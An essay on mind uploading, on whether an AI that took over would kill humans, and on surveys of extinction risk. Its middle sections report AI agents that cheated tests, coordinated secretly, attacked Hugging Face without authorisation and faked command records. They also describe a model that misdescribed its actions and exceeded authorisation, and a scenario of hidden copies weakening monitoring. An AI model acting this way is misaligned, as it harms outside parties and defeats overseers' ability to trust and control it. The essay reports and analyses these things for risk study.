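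The theory also has odd consequences. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of very simple switches, arranged to do nothing useful, would have a higher phi than a human brain, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Chalmers's argument is stronger in one respect, because it doesn't require a complete theory of consciousness. But it assumes that a person who thinks clearly can't be completely wrong about her own experience, which supporters of Tononi's theory have to deny.

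### Whether the copy would be the same person

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the one who was scanned. Suppose a clinic scans Anna without harming her and starts an upload with all her memories. When Anna drinks a coffee, the upload doesn't taste it, so they are two people. If Anna died the next day, few of her friends would think she had survived as the upload. Now suppose the scan destroys her brain. The upload is the same as in the first case, so it is hard to see why Anna's death would make it Anna.

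The objection gets stronger if the clinic starts two uploads, one in Rome and one in Oslo. If both were Anna, they would be the same person as each other, but they can't be, because one can be asleep while the other is awake. Having all of Anna's memories is therefore not enough to be Anna. If we add a rule that an upload is Anna only while no one else has her memories, the upload in Rome would stop being Anna, without feeling anything, when a technician in Oslo restored a backup.

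In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a machine that scans and destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. He also imagines surgeons who put each half of a person's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories. They can't both be him, and neither has a better claim than the other, so neither is. But if only one half had survived, most people would say that he had lived, and the survival of the other half as well can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right sort of connection to a person's memories, intentions and character, even if they are not the same person. Two people can have this connection at once.

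If Parfit is right, Anna could look forward to waking up as an upload much as she looks forward to waking up tomorrow, even if the upload isn't strictly Anna. The connection also comes in degrees, so an upload with 60% of her memories would give her part of what she wants from survival, while a generic emulation like the one Schons expects would give her none of it.

Some philosophers disagree because they think a person is a living animal, so an upload would no more be Anna than a statue of her would. Others believe a person is something beyond body and memories, such as a soul, which might or might not transfer with the scan. Many people who find no flaw in Parfit's reasoning would still refuse to step into his machine.

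Gradual replacement might calm Anna's fears, but it could still produce duplicates. A surgeon who replaced Anna's neurons clump by clump could keep the clumps alive and reassemble them in another body. Both the woman with the artificial brain and the woman with the old neurons would then claim to be Anna, and the second would have a good case.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, which David Bourget and Chalmers ran, about 54% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is death, and about 27% that it is survival. Opinion was more evenly split on a machine like Parfit's, which builds a new body out of ordinary matter, with about 40% for death and 35% for survival. About 44% favoured a psychological account of personal identity, considerably more than regarded uploading as survival. Some who favour that account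 may doubt that a digital emulation would be conscious, or may think that its mental life would have the wrong sort of cause. A person who refuses to be uploaded can cite expert opinion, but philosophers have no special access to the answer.

### What experiments could settle

Experiments could settle whether an emulation works. Researchers could train twenty mice on twenty different mazes, scan their brains and check whether each emulation remembered the maze its mouse had learned. Using a different maze for each mouse would rule out an emulation succeeding by luck. They could then repeat the test with lower and lower scan resolutions until the emulations got lost. This would show how much detail memory requires, the question that most divided the neuroscientists in the survey.

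No similar test would show whether an upload was conscious. A faithful copy of someone who says she is conscious will say so too, whether or not it is conscious, because it reproduces whatever made the original say it. Even if a volunteer went through gradual replacement and announced that nothing had changed, that would provide no evidence, since Chalmers's and Tononi's theories both predict the announcement.

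Experiments on ordinary brains can help a little, because theories of consciousness also make predictions about living people. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium, a group that included supporters of rival theories, published brain recordings from about 250 volunteers. The results contradicted some predictions of both Tononi's theory and its main competitor. Further tests might discredit one of the theories altogether. But researchers can test a theory only on people they can already assume are conscious, so they would have to apply it to a machine without being able to check that it works there.

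The question of identity is harder to settle by experiment. Parfit and someone who thinks uploading is death could agree on every physical fact about Anna's case and still disagree about whether she should be afraid of the scan. A superintelligence might find a better argument than either of them has, but it could not settle the disagreement by taking more measurements.

People may have to decide whether to be uploaded before anyone knows whether they would survive it. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 60% chance that the upload would have her memories, a 50% chance that an upload with her memories would be conscious, and a 50% chance that a conscious copy would give her what she wants from survival. Multiplied together, these give a 15% chance that uploading would give her what she wants. If she had a week to live, she would lose very little by trying. If she were 40 and healthy, she could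 lose perhaps 45 years of expected life to a destructive scan, and she would do better to wait.

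## Whether a superintelligence would care about humans, and whether takeover would mean extinction

Anyone who puts off being uploaded has to stay alive in the meantime, and that could depend on a superintelligence's goals. It might not share or respect human aims, but even if it took over, some or all people might survive. For example, a 40% chance of AI takeover and a 25% chance that a takeover would kill everyone give a 10% chance of extinction by this route. Tests and accidents involving today's AI systems provide some evidence about what goals a superintelligence might have, but estimates of how many people would die in a takeover rest almost entirely on argument.

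### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran many copies as separate agents and meant each to work alone. METR (2026) investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had worked out how to leave messages for one another. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any human telling them to.

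In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, explains that the agents had already found a way to work out the answers to their test by cheating. She had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers, but most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool an automatic scorer, which they expected to check how they had got the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer made no such check, so the agents had no need for this information.

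OpenAI blames the attack partly on reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Attempts to cheat by probing the test's surroundings became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training rewarded them. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so the misconduct was concentrated on tasks that the models had failed to solve honestly.

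Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this sort of behaviour, and Gallow had asked for evidence about whether real systems show it. But a hacking test consists mostly of getting access, so the incident is weaker evidence about what an AI would do on a task like planning a rail timetable.

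The agents took some account of the limits on their behaviour. One reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Another noted that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised, then returned to its goal. In cases like these, the model had learned that a limit existed but gave it less weight than finishing the task.

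Cotra thinks the incident is more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, AI agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. Those copies could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they could gradually gain control of the company, at a time when governments and armies might depend on the same systems. About 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues examined contained a faked record, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but investigators rely on the same records.

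Her scenario requires the company to miss what is happening for a long time. OpenAI's security alarm led to an investigation on 19 July, about a week after the attack began. On 20 September, another OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during training that was supposed to be offline. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI responded much faster in September, but the systems in July weren't trying hard to hide from people. Cotra worries that future systems will try hard to hide, and that the July attack may be the last clear warning.

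### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it went beyond what users had authorised without asking them first.

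The model also showed less of what Mint calls "laziness" when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Suppose someone asks an AI to book a flight and the airline's website rejects her card. A lazy system gives up, while a very persistent one might use her employer's card without asking. Developers want behaviour between these two, and they have to teach it through training that mostly rewards finished tasks.

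Government testers had found similar problems in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute put it in simulated situations where it could attack software suppliers that the task didn't cover. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs it continued even after the testers had told it that anything not listed was off limits. The institute switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards for these tests, and it cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. A system that would never attack a real supplier might attack one it believes is simulated, but it might also mistake a real supplier for a simulated one.

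### Signs that developers can shape an AI's aims

A more reassuring result from 2026 is that Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in its model Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". However, Anthropic is judging its own product. A rating can also be low either because a model has good aims or because it can't yet do much harm, and only good aims would be reassuring about a superintelligence.

In an August 2026 study, AI systems working as researchers mitigated all ten failures that the study targeted. If AI can do alignment research, that research could speed up along with everything else, so an intelligence explosion wouldn't necessarily leave human safety researchers behind. But mitigating a failure doesn't necessarily remove its cause. Somebody also had to identify the ten failures first, and a superintelligence might have a fault that nobody had thought to look for.

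OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra supports both sides. Training produced a model that deceived people more than the last one, but testers noticed, and the company gave up a launch because of it. The same testing would work less well on a system that could tell when people were testing it.

Christiano offers a more general hope that some real kindness might survive in AI systems even if alignment went wrong in other ways. The systems learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and developers train them to behave considerately. Humans did not evolve to be kind to animals, yet many people care about animals at least a little.

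### Whether today's behaviour says anything about a superintelligence

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. It may act nicely for reasons that no longer apply once it is much cleverer and can reshape the world. Similarly, an office worker may be polite to his boss because he is a polite person or because he wants a promotion, and his colleagues can't tell which until after he gets it.

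Critics may suspect that, on this view, no evidence could count against disaster. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They published it on the website of Mechanize, and they report that the company's critics say its work will destroy the world.

A developer can reasonably give bad behaviour more weight than good, though. Suppose the developer thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned model would behave well in 99% of tests, and a misaligned one in 90%, to avoid being retrained. One good result raises the chance that the model is aligned from 50% to only 52%, while one bad result lowers it to 9%. But if the model behaved well in 100 independent tests, the odds would be almost 14,000 to 1 that it was aligned (1.1¹⁰⁰).

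Good behaviour would tell us nothing about a model's aims only if a misaligned model could pass every test, because it could always detect when it was being watched and control itself perfectly. The Hugging Face agents did not have that ability, since they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files that investigators could later read. Good behaviour by models like these is therefore real evidence about their aims, but the evidence becomes weaker as models get better at recognising tests.

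The bad behaviour might not carry over either. The agents were pursuing a high score, a goal they learned in training that OpenAI can change. OpenAI says it now sets stricter requirements for alignment throughout a model's life. A reader of Cotra's essay suggested that the agents weren't rebelling but were trying very hard to complete a task, and that hiding information helped them do it. That fits the evidence well, but the argument for extinction doesn't depend on rebellion. It requires only that a system pursues something other than human welfare and that people are in the way. Still, misbehaviour caused by faulty rewards may be easier to correct than misbehaviour with no known cause.

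### Why slight concern might keep people alive

If misaligned AI took over, the number of deaths would depend on whether it had any reason to keep people alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that everyone would die in about 25% of takeovers and that, on average, a takeover would kill about half of all people. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

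His definitions affect the result. He counts a takeover as extinction if it kills everyone within 300 years. He counts a person as dead if an AI changes her beyond recognition without her consent, but as alive if she agrees to be uploaded.

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that a completely indifferent AI would kill people, probably as a by-product of industrial growth, and with Christiano that an AI would give up very little by sparing them. He thinks sparing them would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and almost certainly by less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. The fraction is small because those resources would take billions of years to use or to lose. For example, if the expansion of the universe carried galaxies out of reach at a steady rate over 10 billion years, a month's delay would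 lose one part in 120 billion of them.

Keeping people alive only as uploads might take about a trillionth of a superintelligence's resources, while preserving the Earth's environment would take more than keeping people in a shelter. An AI that cared only slightly about humans might therefore boil the oceans and house the survivors elsewhere.

The AI might have this concern because of its training. It might also expect someone else to reward it for sparing people. For instance, aliens it met millions of years later might care about other species and trade for living humans. Some philosophers also take seriously the idea of acausal trade, in which two parties cooperate without communicating because each predicts what the other would do. An AI that suspected it was in a simulation run by somebody who rewards mercy might spare people just in case.

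Slight concern for humans wouldn't always be enough to protect them. An impatient AI that valued everything 5% less for each month it had to wait would lose 5% by delaying a month for their sake, far more than a billionth. If several AIs were racing for resources and couldn't agree to slow down, one that waited a month might lose most of its share. An AI might also never get round to protecting humans, just as companies are bad at very small tasks unrelated to their main business, however little those tasks cost.

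### How Greenblatt reaches 25% and 50%

Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would care at least slightly about humans, and a 20% chance that slight concern wouldn't be enough to keep people alive. That gives a 68% chance that such concern lets people survive industrial growth (0.85 × 0.80), which he rounds to 70%. He also gives a 30% chance that an AI would care much more, enough to use more than a thousandth of its resources to keep people alive. This lowers the 20% to 15% and raises the chance of survival to 72%. After a small allowance for AIs that don't want rapid growth, he estimates about a 25% chance that industry kills most people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

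He adds that an AI might want to kill people or alter them drastically, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in its training. It might also kill people to win or keep power.

| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that most people die, and smaller losses in other cases |
| A motive to kill or alter people | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
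| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people on average, including the cases in which everyone dies |

If we treat the three causes as independent, the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds 26 percentage points, so the expected share of people who die in a takeover is about half.

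Combining the parts of his estimate also gives a figure close to the 35%. In takeovers that don't end in extinction, industry would kill about 16% of people on average, the struggle for power about 21%, and hostile motives up to 4%. The share that survives all three is about 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.96, or 64%, so 36% die. Each figure started as a guess, so their consistency doesn't show that they are accurate.

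The 85% chance of slight concern matters most, because lowering it alone can make extinction more likely than survival. A commenter on the notes shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put it at no more than 10 to 15%. He gave a 1% chance that training would produce the right kind of concern, reasoning that developers who could do that would probably have prevented the takeover. If the chance of slight concern is 12%, and AIs without it kill everyone, extinction becomes almost 90% likely.

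The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle which of them is right. Some agents had slight concern about unauthorised harm and attacked anyway, but respecting that concern would have meant giving up on their task, whereas the hypothetical AI in Greenblatt's argument would give up only a billionth of what it wanted. A better test would measure how often AI systems avoid a small harm to strangers when they would give up almost nothing by doing so, though the results might not hold for a much more capable system.

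### Why Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that slight concern would help

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up even a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". They think humans acquire preferences from whatever they encounter partly because of peer pressure and a tribal past, and an AI has neither. If Anyone Builds It also lists many ways the result could be terrible even if an AI had this preference and devoted a billionth of the universe to it. An AI that granted every wish might end humanity the first time somebody wished for that. Another might keep people alive under the moral standards of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal.

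They also argue that an AI's preferences would interfere with one another. Given the chance, people who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive. Similarly, an AI that liked humans might want to improve them by removing whatever it found unpleasant in them. If it made everyone permanently cheerful and obedient, Greenblatt would probably count the old population as dead too.

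Most of their examples count more strongly against a good life than against survival, since people who live under the morals of the 2020s or in a badly governed simulation are still alive. The argument gives good reason to think that slight concern for people wouldn't lead to a wonderful future, but the case for extinction also requires that hardly any form of concern would keep people alive and recognisable. An AI's concern must be exactly right to give people everything they want, but even quite crude concern can keep them fed.

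### The exchange between Christiano and Soares

In his long reply to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, not 99%, and said Soares had explained neither number. He pointed out that sparing humans would take few resources and that minds easily acquire small preferences. Most societies would give up a trillionth of their resources, about $100 a year for all of humanity, to protect the environment, help aliens or treat fictional characters well. He knew of no convincing account of AI psychology that made it certain an AI wouldn't care about its creators even that much.

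His 50% estimate depends largely on conflict. If powerful AIs fought one another, each might need to grow fast or seize the resources people need to survive in order to win, even if all of them would have preferred to spare people. A few days' head start would barely matter to AIs as a group but could decide a war between two of them. Christiano considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He also thought that a fairly weak AI might kill many people because it had no gentler way to control them, whereas a very powerful one could easily leave them alive. On this view, a takeover by a superintelligence might be less deadly than one by something weaker.

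Soares thought a single AI could win quickly, so he didn't expect the long fights over resources that Christiano considered the main way humans would die. He was still pessimistic about survival because he expected an AI that cared about "something kinda like humans" to replace people with an improved imitation, which he counted as killing them. He thought it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He also said he wasn't highly confident in ruling out a small future for humanity, perhaps on an asteroid turned into a computer.

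Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as death. If an AI scanned Anna's brain, destroyed her body and sold the scan to aliens who woke her up a million years later, Soares would say the AI had killed her, but Greenblatt would say she survived if she would have agreed to it on reflection. Someone who accepts Parfit's view of survival could agree with Greenblatt, while someone who thinks a person is a living animal would agree with Soares.

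Another commenter in the thread, apparently Greenblatt, first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that if it did, it would kill everyone. Together these make extinction 33% likely after a takeover. He later lowered the 50% estimate to about 20%. No new experiment explains the change, so the later figure isn't necessarily more reliable.

### Why Levin expects few deaths or almost no survivors

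In a response to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin says he expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone, and doubts it would kill about half of humanity. Counting futures with and without a takeover, he gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction alive, in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

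Levin argues that people would fight back before industry boiled the oceans, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them as a threat. For industry to kill them by accident instead, the AI would have to care about people just enough to take power without killing them, but not enough to mind killing billions as a side effect. He adds that societies can hold out for a long time and then collapse suddenly. A pandemic, for example, kills a far larger share of the people it infects once hospitals overflow and drug factories close. He compares a takeover to plane crashes with at least one death, of which about half kill everyone on board and only a few kill an intermediate share.

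The comparison with plane crashes is weak, because an AI, unlike a crash, can choose whom to spare. Some disasters also leave survivors who rebuild, as the Black Death did after killing perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. His argument about resistance is better, but it applies mainly before the AI has won. In the takeover Greenblatt describes, AIs end up with effectively all power, and people who couldn't stop the takeover would have little chance of stopping the industry that followed.

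Levin also thinks that a rogue superintelligence might not weigh what it would gain or lose as carefully as Greenblatt assumes. Today's systems, he says, usually defy people when they hallucinate or slip into a malicious character, so a future one might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed itself. The Hugging Face agents fit this description only in part. They worked together patiently for days, which doesn't resemble a breakdown, but they did it because of a false belief about the scorer. An AI with a similarly false belief that people were dangerous could kill them without gaining anything.

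Levin puts expected deaths, given a takeover, at around 89%. He doesn't show the steps, but the figure follows if every takeover is in his first two groups, meaning none kills fewer than 1% of people, and if half of humanity dies on average in the second. The two groups have a total probability of 37%, and expected deaths are 29 + 4 = 33 percentage points, or 89% of 37. If 10 of the 63 points in his largest group were peaceful takeovers, expected deaths would fall to 70% (33 ÷ 47). His high figure therefore depends on how many takeovers would kill almost no one, while Greenblatt's lower one depends on how often AIs would have slight concern for humans.

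### How much the difference matters

Greenblatt doubts that the answer should change what people do. In his view, a takeover would be a catastrophe whether it killed 25% or 90% of people, and the survivors would have no power over their future. Soares cares mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe, and thinks losing nearly all of it would be a tragedy even if some people lived on in a small corner.

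A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that telling people everyone will almost certainly die misleads them if that isn't true, just as it would be wrong for climate activists to claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares replied, as he had to Christiano, that his post was only about an indifferent AI.

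The difference also matters to anyone deciding how much risk to accept. Suppose a 50-year-old with an incurable illness thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will lead to a takeover and an 80% chance that it will lead to a cure. If a takeover kills everyone, she has an 80% chance of survival. If it kills half of all people, and she is as likely to be spared as anyone else, she has a 90% chance of surviving the takeover period, though she might not get the cure if there is a takeover. She might find the gamble more attractive on Greenblatt's figures than on Levin's, even though she thinks a takeover is equally likely either way.

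## What researchers and forecasters expect, and how well they have done

Greenblatt's and Levin's figures are individual guesses, but others have put similar questions to thousands of AI researchers and to forecasters with a good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The groups' median estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, or in some surveys permanently disempower it, range from 0.38% to 25%. Much of that gap comes from differences in who answered and exactly what they estimated.

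### What AI researchers expect

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Grace leads research at AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that has run the survey since 2016. Respondents had to assume that machines will eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stronger condition than AGI. They divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

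The median researcher gave a 10% chance to an extremely good outcome and a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. About 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Grace and her colleagues also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each researcher saw one of three versions of the question. In the general version, 47% gave it at least a 10% chance. That share was 41% when the question covered only the next 100 years, and 51% when it covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. Such disasters can't be more likely than AI disasters in general, but different people answered each version, so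 the difference could be chance. On the earlier question about five outcomes, 38% gave the worst one at least a 10% chance.

The researchers disagreed widely. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the median answer to the general version of the question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. A few high answers pull the mean up. For example, if five people answered 1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 70%, the median would be 5% and the mean 17.4%, and neither number would describe what most of them think.

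AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team analysed 1,580 responses. On the general version, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. The doubling overstates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023, 47% had already given at least 10%, so the median would have doubled if four more researchers in every hundred had moved from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The researchers gave these answers long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

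### What forecasters and safety specialists expect

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually well in earlier contests, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report median estimates of 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI specialists and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general. Participants spent months reading and answering one another's arguments, but the specialists and superforecasters disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start, so the superforecasters weren't sceptical just because they hadn't heard the case for worrying.

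AI safety leaders give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, and the range was 5% to 95%. People who thought the risk negligible are unlikely to have chosen this work or been invited, so the median is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort put into preventing people from seizing power with AI, while the group on average wanted slightly less put into preventing misaligned AI from taking over.

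The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gives a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and finds new cures for cancer. The average expert gives a 28% chance of slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant. A commenter who checked the full report thinks the institute misreported the answers behind both percentages. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also from the institute, experts give a roughly 25% chance that two more large democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly.

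### Different disasters under similar names

The surveys and the tournament didn't all cover the same event, and some set no time limit.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Time limit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | None | 5% |
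| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | None | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

Two people with identical expectations could give very different answers, depending on which question they were asked and what they count as disempowerment. Someone who expects a comfortable life under a benevolent AI dictator could answer 0% in the first two rows and 90% in the last. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment fairly likely and not necessarily bad. Another wouldn't call an outcome disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

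Extinction is also much harder to bring about than a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even if civilisation collapsed, something else would have to kill the survivors, who would be spread across the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. The 2022 tournament had a separate question about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of humanity within a few years. The AI specialists gave that a 12% chance by 2100, four times their figure for extinction. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel about at least 10% of humanity dying, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. If 10% died, that would be more than 800 million people, and over seven billion would still be alive.

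Some researchers use a far lower threshold than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged that 18 of them had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody did anything new to prevent it. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining the 18 figures, because the risks overlap. Treating them as independent 10% chances would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸), which the experts never claimed.

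The same problem affects the estimates that made news in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving could agree with Hubinger about the next ten years and still give a much higher figure, if he expects most of the danger to come later.

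### Whether the questions push people towards alarming answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them are written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that in some, respondents have to assume somebody will build machines that outperform humans at everything. He is right that some questions include that assumption, but it can't explain much of the result, because the three direct questions about extinction didn't include it and the answers to them were slightly higher.

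His broader objection is harder to dismiss, because mentioning extinction may make it seem more likely. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words, according to Portfolio. This is consistent with a median of 10%, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. But it does show that most AI researchers don't bring up extinction unprompted.

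Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change the answers. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked college graduates about existential risk from AI, they gave some of them examples of the odds of unlikely events. Those graduates gave estimates almost a million times lower than the others did, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but Grace and colleagues admit that a similar effect is possible.

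They found that the wording of their own questions about timing strongly affected the answers. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every *job* only by 2116. A job consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. People asked to name the year in which they would expect a 50% chance gave dates 17 years away, while the answers of people asked to estimate the chance for given years implied dates 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the published dates depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves.

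Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, complained that nobody had specified how AI would cause extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientists must be able to prove or disprove a claim. Neither a bare percentage nor a confident claim that the risk is zero meets that standard. Grace replied to her critics that it is still worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. Her survey can measure this even if the researchers are wrong about the risk.

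### Whether the respondents are typical

Only 15% of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% did in 2024. In the worst case, such low response rates could make the results meaningless. If 47% of the 15% who answered gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7% (if nobody else would have given that answer) to 92% (if everybody else would have).

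The real uncertainty is probably much smaller. Grace and her colleagues paid participants, revealed little about the subject in the invitation, and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so campaigners can't have dominated the sample. Respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, perhaps because thinking about the arguments makes people more worried, or because worried people think about them more.

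Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspects that junior researchers, who get less email, were more likely to reply, and objects that the survey left out AI ethics conferences. Grace's team found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes, but leaving out the ethics conferences could still have skewed the results. Researchers at AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers now let them publish less.

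Averages also leave out people who refuse to guess. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80%, others called it low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Hinton told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but still said that 10% within a decade seemed not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

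AI models' answers vary less than people's. Kauk asked 241 models the general version of the question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Surveys, experts, forecasters or the like came up in 18% of the models' explanations. The models were probably trained on published human estimates, so their agreement adds almost no independent evidence.

### How earlier predictions turned out

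Many of the tournament's questions have now passed their deadlines, and its participants badly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported in July 2025 that their AIs had reached that level. Across four questions about AI's performance, the institute found that the superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. The institute concluded in 2026 that the median expert on its newer panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

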